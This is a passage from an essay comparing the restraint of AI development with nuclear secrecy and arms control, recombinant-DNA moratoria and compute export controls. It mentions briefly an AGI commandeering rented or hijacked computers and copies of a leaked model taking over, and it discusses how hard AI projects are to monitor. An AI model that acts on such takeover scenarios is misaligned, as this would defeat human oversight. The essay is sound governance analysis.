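The physicists of 1939 were an even smaller group, and at first they failed to bind themselves. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a study by Grace, people had cited him as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years in advance and successfully acted to reduce the danger. MIRI wanted to know whether this was true and whether it held any lessons for AI. Spencer Weart's 1976 history supports the claim that Szilard predicted the technology, but suggests that his success was late and incomplete.

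Szilard's first idea was to patent the chain reaction. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace pointed out to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, that a patent usually makes an invention more public. But Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret, as Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret*. In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent to make money.

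News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if a fissioning nucleus released enough neutrons to split other nuclei. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. When Szilard asked him to keep fission research secret, he answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

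In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about another matter and did not mention secrecy. The French group took Szilard's letter as one man's private idea. When no cable came, they assumed he had dropped it, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

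The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi hated the idea but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication. Over the next few weeks, Szilard's friends nearly organised the whole field outside the dictatorships to do the same. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr, who doubted that secrecy would work, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe.

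At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, another refugee, cabled the plan to Paris. The French replied that it was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported the key result. But the service had confused the neutrons that mattered with others that could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and asked again. Joliot answered, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

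Joliot and his colleagues had several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. The French thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They were more interested in nuclear power, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for it. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially as its only promoters seemed to be two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of German hands.

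Weart thinks the French would have found Szilard's plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Berg's 1974 letter came from people of that rank. Joliot also had more to lose than Watson did. The biologists were asking everyone to stop, so a laboratory that waited did not fall behind. Szilard was asking people to continue the work and give up the credit, at least for the time being.

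On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes. Perhaps only two groups in the world were doing these experiments in early 1939, but the plan still failed because one of them refused.

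### The secrecy that came later

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral countries carried on. Szilard held back his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they could not publish, since they had not yet made their names. The US government's uranium committee took no action. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

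Physicists were already withholding some results. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, eventually told him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves and got the wrong answer, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and could never get enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

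Around the beginning of June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began writing to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that they send any paper on fission to a committee of physicists before printing it. In the middle of the month, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two Berkeley physicists studying new heavy elements, published an important clue to making plutonium without seeing the connection with fission. Other physicists, some in Britain, protested the publication, and their protests strengthened the case for secrecy. The editors agreed to Breit's plan. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American journals published on fission, and the government had no part in it. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier but now felt the country was practically at war.

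Breit succeeded partly because France was falling to the German army and partly because he worked through the editor who handled nearly all important American physics papers. Physicists could ignore Szilard more easily than they could ignore that editor. NIH had similar power over biologists.

But Breit's committee restricted only publication. American physicists kept working on fission, and their secrecy helped their country build the bomb first. This makes the committee a poor substitute for what the biologists did, at least for anyone who wants to stop a dangerous technology. Ord (2022), a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, cautions in a later study of the bomb that a complex process so dependent on chance might turn out differently a second time. The outcome in 1939 depended on a cable that never came and a mistake in a news release, so it is weak evidence that scientists cannot keep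 such a pact, though it does suggest that these pacts break easily.

### The AI researchers at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, under its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009 (Wallach and Allen 2009, *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). The place was almost certainly chosen deliberately, since Selman, who co-chaired the panel, describes the meeting in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* as "modeled after" the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA.

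The panel was smaller than the 1975 conference and consisted entirely of specialists. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, the roboticist who had challenged Joy in 2001. The participants included none of the writers who had been warning about an intelligence explosion. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) describe the members as leading AI researchers.

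The AAAI panel worked in three groups, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. One group considered the near term, another considered more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third considered legal and ethical problems. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether and when machines might reach or surpass human abilities. It also asked whether research guidelines would be valuable and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. On paper, this was close to what the biologists had done.

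The outcome was very different. Most members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel favoured more research but also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Selman says members felt that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. He adds that the warnings had come from outside AI, and that members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

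In 1974 the warnings had come from inside the field, though not always from the people whose work was at stake. Pollack said that he was free to worry about Berg's experiment because his own career did not depend on the technique. Had he been using it, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. He described a "shade" that comes over people's eyes when a problem affects their own work. Watson likewise noticed that scientists at Asilomar tended to consider their own experiments safe and their neighbours' doubtful. The same bias may have affected the AI panel, whose members had spent their careers on the technology they were judging. It would be unfair to give this much weight, however, because in 2009 there was no dangerous experiment to postpone, and a sceptic with nothing at stake might well have reached the same conclusion.

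Selman reports that within about five years a good fraction of AI researchers had come to take the risks more seriously, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This change makes the panel's judgement look more like a response to how well AI programs performed in 2009 than the settled view of the profession.

### Developers who belonged to no group

Even if the panel had been alarmed, it would have had trouble binding everyone who might build AGI. Several AI-risk writers made parts of this point. Joy had pointed to small groups and More to hidden ones. Goertzel and Pitt wanted volunteers to build AGI in the open, which would let anybody take the software and continue developing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, also favoured open-source development, though he wanted regulation as well. Volunteers scattered across several countries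 have no common employer or funder who could threaten to withdraw a grant.

A missing piece of AGI might also come from people who did not know they were working on it. McMillan and Abelson published their clue to plutonium because they were thinking about something else. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought a conceptual breakthrough might suddenly let AGI run on much less hardware, and such an idea could come from a mathematician or a neuroscientist who had never heard of the AAAI panel. It might be harder to screen for than the physicists' papers, which Breit could send to a committee because he knew roughly what a dangerous paper would be about.

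Yampolskiy had proposed something close to the NIH system. Universities already have boards that review research on human subjects, and he wanted similar boards to review research that might lead to AGI. These new boards could supervise a project, limit its funding or forbid it. This might have worked for academic AI, but it would have done little to restrain companies, or armed forces, which had their own reasons to want intelligent machines. As Sotala and Yampolskiy note, the US Congress had asked in 2000 for a third of the military's long-range strike aircraft to fly without pilots by 2010.

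The experts also disagreed about whether there was anything to restrain. Sotala and Yampolskiy list eminent scientists who thought AGI remote, including Gordon Moore, Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker, and three co-authors who called the belief that it would arrive this century a matter of religious faith. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that expertise in AI did little to help people predict when AGI would arrive, because nobody gets quick feedback on a forecast about events decades away. By contrast, a biologist who doubted Pollack's fears could check them against the mouse experiments a few years later.

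Peer pressure is much less effective on people who reject the purpose of a rule, and a few people in the AI debate did not share the aim of preventing human extinction. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, suggested that the destruction of humanity by machines might not matter on a cosmic scale, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich thought extinction acceptable if the machines kept only the good in human nature. Watson, by contrast, thought the danger from recombinant DNA was negligible but did not want an epidemic.

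The biologists' record still weakens the argument a little. Their moratorium held even though their technique was spreading fast and many of them thought the fears were exaggerated. But it did not have to last long or withstand anyone determined to break it. The AI-risk writers were asking for a restraint that would last for decades without a single violation.

### The attempts since 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. The participants agreed on 23 statements known as the Asilomar AI Principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict controls. The signatories included heads of AI laboratories, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so the conference was closer to a gathering of the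 people in charge than the 2009 panel had been. But the principles had no equivalent of the ten-litre limit or the ban on cloning toxin genes. A developer could sign them without changing anything it did, and it would be hard to show afterwards that it had broken them.

In March 2023 the same institute made a more specific request in an open letter, asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Like Berg's panel, the institute named a kind of work and proposed a temporary halt. Thousands of people signed, including leading academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major laboratory paused in response. Most of the signatories could not have trained such a system, so they were asking others to stop, as Pollack had asked Berg. Elon Musk, who had the means to train one, signed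 the letter and announced a new AI company that July.

Biologists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The meeting was about biotechnology, and AI came up mainly because of what it might help biologists make. It was therefore not another attempt to restrain AGI, but it did deal with the problem Berg and Rees had described, that the field had become far larger and more commercial since 1975.

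By then AI had moved in the opposite direction in one respect, because training the most capable models had become so expensive that only a handful of companies did it. The early writers had worried about hobbyists and hidden groups, but these developers were few enough to meet in one room. If the danger comes from the largest models, the identifiable group that seemed to be missing in 2012 now exists. It would disappear if somebody found a much cheaper method, as biologists did in 1972.

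A small group is not necessarily able to bind itself. The French and Columbia physicists could have agreed between their two laboratories to keep fission research secret, but they failed because the French did not trust the others to keep quiet and had money to raise. AI companies are rivals with investors to satisfy, so their position is closer to Joliot's than to Berg's. They also have no common funder that could act as NIH did. And industry in the 1970s followed rules made by academics who were ahead of it, but AI companies are ahead of the academics who are asking them for restraint.

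In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In one way they resemble Berg's panel more than the 2023 signatories do, because they work for the organisations that build the systems. But Berg ran his own laboratory. When he decided not to put SV40 into bacteria, the experiment stopped, because no one above him wanted it done and his staff could not overrule him.

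Berg's student Janet Mertz is a better comparison for an engineer at an AI company. Within days of Pollack's objection, she decided to leave the project, even if the chance of harm was minute, because she did not want to be the person who had "created a monster that killed a million people". But she could decide only for herself, and it took Berg to decide for the laboratory. Similarly, it took Pegram to keep the carbon figure secret after Szilard had failed to persuade Fermi. An engineer at an AI company can resign or refuse a task, but the company keeps the computers and the code and can give the work to someone else.

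A thousand engineers acting together would be much harder to replace than one, particularly if they included the few people who know how to run the largest training projects. They could slow a company down, and the threat of a slowdown might persuade its managers to negotiate. But to bind their employers as Berg bound his laboratory, they would have to go beyond signing a letter and be prepared to stop working, and enough of their colleagues at rival companies would have to stop at the same time.

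## Materials that could be counted and controlled

By the 1950s thousands of people understood fission, and governments that wanted to limit nuclear weapons could not count on physicists to refuse the work. Arms controllers therefore focused more on fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs and which only large, unusual factories can make. Fissile material is a material chokepoint, meaning a scarce physical input that a project cannot do without and that others can monitor or withhold. Most of the early AI-risk writers who considered the question thought AI had nothing comparable, but so far they have been wrong about the most advanced systems.

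### How much material makes a bomb

More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Bomb makers want uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in thousands of centrifuges. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. The alternative is plutonium, which a reactor makes from some of the uranium-238 in its fuel. Workers dissolve the used fuel to extract the plutonium, and they need thick shielding because the fuel is dangerously radioactive.

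Enriching uranium and producing plutonium are both expensive. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that did this work. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent.

Inspectors need to know how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA's glossary for inspectors (IAEA, 2022) includes the term "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, this is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 per cent or more. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because somebody would have to enrich the material further before using it. These figures allow for losses in manufacture,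 so they are larger than some bombs need. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The total weight of uranium depends on its enrichment. At 90 per cent, about 28 kilograms of metal contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and one person could just about lift it. At the 4 per cent typical of power stations, it takes nearly two tonnes of uranium to supply 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and with natural uranium it takes more than ten. Eight kilograms of plutonium takes up less than half a litre. The finished material would therefore be easy to smuggle, so the agency tries to account for it at the plants, before anybody can carry it away.

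This accounting covers most of the world, though Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* shows that the IAEA reported only on selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Determined governments have also got past the chokepoint. Pakistan enriched its uranium with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. But this took years and a large industrial programme, which gave other governments time to notice.

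### What the biologists had instead

A biologist who wanted to splice genes in 1974 needed a laboratory, reagents and a grant, but no material that could be counted and controlled the way plutonium could.

An outsider could learn little from the laboratory, because biologists used the same incubators and glassware for nearly everything else. Biotechnology still has this problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* draws on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between biological weapons and missiles in silos. A silo is fixed and easy to recognize, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

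The reagents looked easier to control for a short time, while the cutting enzymes were hard to obtain. But the enzymes came from bacteria, so a laboratory with the right strain could make its own. Plasmids multiplied inside their bacterial hosts, so nobody could keep useful accounts of them. A biologist given a tube by a colleague could grow more overnight and pass some on, whereas a government that puts 8 kilograms of plutonium into a bomb has to make another 8 kilograms for the next one.

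Grants gave NIH power over universities that needed its money, but a company or an army could pay for the experiments itself. The moratorium held anyway, so a short voluntary pause evidently does not require control over a key material. Such control matters more when some parties intend to cheat, as the Soviet weapons programme later did.

### The claim that AI needed only people and computers

Joy wrote in 2000 that ideas did not need to be mined. Later writers compared AI with nuclear weapons more carefully. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) noted that people who expected AI regulation to fail sometimes cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, and he set out to examine how intelligent software differed from nuclear weapons.

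Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong wrote that a bomb project depends on rare materials, big specialised machines and other "easily identifiable inputs". They thought AI work needed only skilled researchers and computing hardware. They expected anyone enforcing an agreement to monitor computers as well as scientists, but they did not regard computers as rare and easy to identify, as plutonium is.

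John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, went further in *Accelerating AI* (2010), writing that a bomb takes substantial infrastructure but that people could do AI research "in a garage". Few technologies go into a nuclear bomb, he argued, whereas there were many possible routes to human-level AI and researchers would probably discover more. He added that most groups other than states could not afford a bomb, but the institutions doing AI research were "no richer than colleges". He also doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

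McGinnis expected computing power to become extremely cheap. He cited Kurzweil's calculation that a mobile phone was a thousand times as powerful as all the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965 and cost a millionth as much. He thought hardware would probably match the human brain between 2025 and 2030, leaving only the problem of software, which a few clever people can write at their desks. He was also arguing that the government should fund research into "friendly AI" instead of regulating AI, a policy that looks more attractive if regulation cannot work.

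James Miller imagined how this kind of secrecy would affect governments. In *Singularity Rising* he wrote speeches for a fictional American president, several of which he posted in a discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online essay by Brian Tomasik. In one speech, the president has little hope of spying on the Chinese programme because it consists of "only twenty software engineers". He considers letting each country monitor the other, but decides that both would set up fake programmes for the other to watch. In another, the American developers work in submarines that the Chinese cannot find. Miller considered projects of different sizes, and also imagined a Chinese project too big to hide, which American spies locate and the president orders the air force to bomb.

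Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, suggested that robotic or nanotechnological weapons might be better analogues for AI than nuclear weapons, because people could build them more secretly. One participant in the online discussion thought building AI might eventually require only a few programmers in a few rooms.

Sotala and Yampolskiy repeated the claim, citing McGinnis and Miller, but added that cutting-edge high-technology research tends to need major investment and that even fairly modest surveillance might detect it. This qualification takes up one sentence in a long survey, and it has held up better than the original claim.

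The garage was a reasonable image at the time, since an inspector would have had to search a private home to find the most important AI project of 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained a program called AlexNet in a bedroom at his parents' house, using two graphics cards made for video games. AlexNet beat every rival in that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and its win led much of the field to adopt its methods.

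### What the hardware comparison left out

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave figures that seemed to support the idea of abundant hardware. Hans Moravec had estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Bostrom had put it at around 10¹⁷. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10¹⁶, and the five-hundredth fastest about 10¹³. The fastest machine could therefore already have run a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate, or a tenth of one by Bostrom's. These ratios are rough because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warned, the operations in the brain estimates and the computer ratings were not directly comparable.

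Early AI-risk writers used the term "hardware overhang" for the possibility that hardware would keep improving until there was enough to run millions of AGIs once somebody found the software. This was consistent with a hidden project, because a small team with the crucial idea could use computers that were already everywhere.

The comparison covers how fast a mind runs once it exists, but not how much computing it takes to produce one. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing most of its abilities by hand. Training means running the system over an enormous quantity of text or other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The quantity of processing used to train or run a system is called compute, and training a leading system takes a huge amount of it.

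As of September 2025, the highest estimate for a training run from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from public information, was 5×10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The fastest computer of 2012, Titan at Oak Ridge, reached 1.76×10¹⁶ operations per second on the standard test. Running at that speed the whole time, it would have needed about 2.8×10¹⁰ seconds, or 900 years, to do the same work.

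A fairer comparison with the brain would count the operations it performs while a person is learning. Over thirty years, or just under a billion seconds, a brain would perform about 10²³ operations at Moravec's rate and about 10²⁶ at Bostrom's.

| Computation | Operations | Time on a machine doing 10¹⁶ a second |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlexNet, 2012 | about 5×10¹⁷ | under a minute |
| Thirty years of a brain, at Moravec's rate | about 10²³ | about 4 months |
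| Training GPT-4, released in 2023 | about 2×10²⁵ | about 60 years |
| Thirty years of a brain, at Bostrom's rate | about 10²⁶ | about 300 years |
| Training Grok 4, released in 2025 | about 5×10²⁶ | about 1,600 years |

The figures for the trained models are Epoch AI's estimates. Between AlexNet and Grok 4, the compute used in a notable training run grew about a billionfold, far faster than chips improved, because developers also bought more chips. Someone who used Bostrom's brain estimate to calculate the compute needed for learning would have come within a factor of about five of the Grok 4 figure. The brain estimates were therefore not absurd, but the writers used them to estimate the compute needed to run a system rather than train it.

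None of this shows how much compute AGI requires. A future program might learn as efficiently as a person, and if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, its developer would then need surprisingly little compute. The early writers could not rule that out, and nobody can now. But the systems people built became capable largely by using more compute, which made the hardware scarce.

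### Treating chips like uranium

In 2022 Nvidia introduced the H100, a chip that soon became standard for training large models. In practice it might sustain about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A hundred thousand of them would take about five months to perform 5×10²⁶ operations. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $2.5 billion. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a hundred thousand American homes.

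The propulsion plant of a large missile submarine delivers a few tens of megawatts, so Miller's plan would need several submarines, even if the computers fit on board and the crew turned off the engines.

Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. In this respect chips are easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

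The United States began to use this position in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a modified H100 that fell just within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover the H800 too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China.

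Export controls are evidence that compute can serve as a chokepoint, but American officials used them to keep China behind while American companies went ahead as fast as they could, not to restrain AI in general. A nuclear equivalent would be a country that withheld uranium from its rivals while enriching as much as possible at home.

In the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments could make AI safer by controlling computing power, or compute. They thought compute was easier to control than data or algorithms because people can detect it, count it and deny others access to it, and because few companies supply it. Others have proposed tracking who owns advanced chips and where they are, much as governments track fissile material.

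Data centres are fairly easy to find because they need new power lines, large cooling systems and often their own generators. Analysts can estimate their size from satellite photographs and building permits. The nuclear analogy is weaker for what a data centre has produced. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with AI, where an improved model sends no radioactive dust across a border.

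*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a related objection to a proposal that rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. They could do this only if they could tell how close each project was. Satellite photographs can show a project's cooling towers but can't reveal its algorithms, and Arnold thinks judging a project's progress is harder than the proposal's supporters admit.

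Lawmakers have also used compute as a rough measure of danger, much as the biologists used ten litres of culture. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

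### How the chokepoint leaks

If export controls were meant to give the United States a commanding lead over China in AI, they had not done so by early 2025. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is no longer current, and a small gap in test scores may hide a larger difference in what the models can do.

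The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. That would be enough to train Grok 4 if one buyer had them all, though smuggled chips presumably end up with many buyers. A chip inspector can tolerate losing track of a few hundred chips, because nobody can train a leading model on so few, but 8 kilograms of missing plutonium may be enough for a bomb.

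Companies can also rent computing power that they cannot buy. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned in a footnote that Amazon and Google already rented out vast amounts by the hour, and elsewhere that criminals had taken over networks of up to 350,000 computers. They worried about an AGI doing this, but a developer could try it too. Ordinary computers scattered over the internet exchange data too slowly for the way companies now train their largest models, so rented data centres are a bigger problem than hijacked computers. Renting lets a Chinese company use chips that never enter China.

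Better algorithms are harder to control than smuggling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could have been anywhere from five to fourteen. That winter, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model trained with about 3×10²⁴ operations on roughly 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. V3 at least matched the original GPT-4, which had taken about six times as much compute less than two years earlier. This reduction is close to what a halving every eight months would predict. DeepSeek had hidden nothing and had even published its methods, but its results with limited hardware still shocked many people in the United States.

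If the same rate continued for five years, a developer could match Grok 4 with about 3×10²⁴ operations, as much as DeepSeek used for V3. At the slowest rate in Epoch's range, the developer would need about as much as GPT-4 took. Chips will also improve, so the number of chips needed will fall faster than the number of operations. Nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving this fast, but any steady improvement would eventually make a fixed limit obsolete.

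Nuclear technology has had a milder version of this problem. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime enrichment methods needed, and Iran installed some inside a mountain. But that improvement took decades, and while it made the plants smaller, it did little to reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb.

Copying a finished model is much easier than training one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about a byte each, so the model fits on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive. DeepSeek put it on the internet for anyone to download. People who download or steal a model's weights get the result of its training without needing the compute that produced it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A government that controlled only the largest training runs might therefore delay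 the spread of a dangerous ability by months.

Copies of a stolen model still need chips to run on. One good server can run the model for a few people, but running millions of copies, as in the hardware overhang that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, takes another large data centre. Limits on chips could therefore slow an intelligence explosion or a takeover by large numbers of copies even after the model had leaked, but they would do much less to stop one person from using a single copy to help commit a crime.

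Chips also have many innocent uses. Uranium has some too, but enrichment to 90 per cent strongly suggests a weapons programme, because power stations do not normally need it. Vaynman and Volpe make this contrast in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible infrastructure, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same thing. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different, perhaps by running them on distinct hardware. That would help with weapons, but not much with the AGI that the early writers feared, which might come from a company's best commercial model.

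### Which part of the claim survives

McGinnis's garage scenario was the most clearly wrong. By 2025 the companies with the most capable models were spending billions of dollars on buildings visible from space. He assumed, as Miller did in some scenarios, that cheaper computing would make AI projects cheaper, but developers spent the savings on larger models. Shulman and Armstrong correctly identified researchers and hardware as the inputs, but they underestimated how much hardware a leading project would need and overestimated how many companies could supply it.

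The claim still holds for knowledge and finished software, which people can copy easily. This suggests that AI has resembled both precedents at different stages. A company training a leading model depends on something scarce and heavy, as a bomb maker does. Once trained, the model is more like one of Cohen's plasmids, which anyone with suitable equipment can multiply.

How useful the chokepoint is therefore depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the most advanced system in the world is dangerous, its developers will probably go on needing enormous data centres, which governments can watch. But if any system above a fixed level of ability is dangerous, smaller and smaller projects will be able to build one each year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and within a decade or so they might be counting the computers of universities and ordinary businesses.

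## Inspection and penalties

A limit on uranium or computing power does little unless someone checks compliance and violators face penalties. Governments faced this problem within months of Hiroshima, and the first American experts officially assigned to study it concluded that inspectors alone could not solve it.

### Why the first plan did not rely on inspectors

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee to work out a policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the technical work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. The State Department published the result, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that March.

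The board first considered letting each country run its own mines and plants, promise not to build bombs, and accept inspection. It rejected this because peaceful and military work were the same until a late stage, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, and the board doubted that able scientists would want to make a career of inspection. Governments would still compete to lead in peaceful atomic energy, and each success would bring them closer to a bomb.

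The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Countries could keep safer activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant outside the authority would be illegal and inspectors would not need to find out what it was for.

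The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. The board proposed no penalties beyond this. It expected the warning to give other countries time to protect themselves.

### Baruch's penalties and the order of disarmament

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but thought a treaty without punishments was worthless. He wanted violators to face swift and certain penalties that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Acheson thought this would only give the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the treaty. If a great power broke the agreement, punishing it would probably mean war, whatever the voting rules were.

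The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Under Baruch's plan, countries would first sign the treaty and set up the authority, which would survey the world's uranium, including deposits inside the Soviet Union. It would then take over mines and plants in stages, and the United States would share its knowledge as the controls came into effect. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. Until then, Stalin would have to let foreigners inspect his country while the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb. That July, during the negotiations, the United States exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll.

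Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for the secret Soviet bomb project. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Russian leaders often called for abolishing weapons they did not yet have, while American diplomats, who were usually ahead, often preferred to keep things as they were. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

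Stalin might have refused any version, but each side had a reasonable objection to the other's timetable, which would have left it exposed during the transition.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Two decades later, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments adopted roughly the arrangement that Lilienthal's board had rejected, in which countries keep their own plants and international inspectors check them. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check these declarations by taking measurements and comparing buildings with their declared layouts. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anybody has opened a container.

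The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between recorded and measured material is rarely zero, since measurements have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. In a large plant, these errors can hide the loss of enough material for a bomb. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and continuous monitoring.

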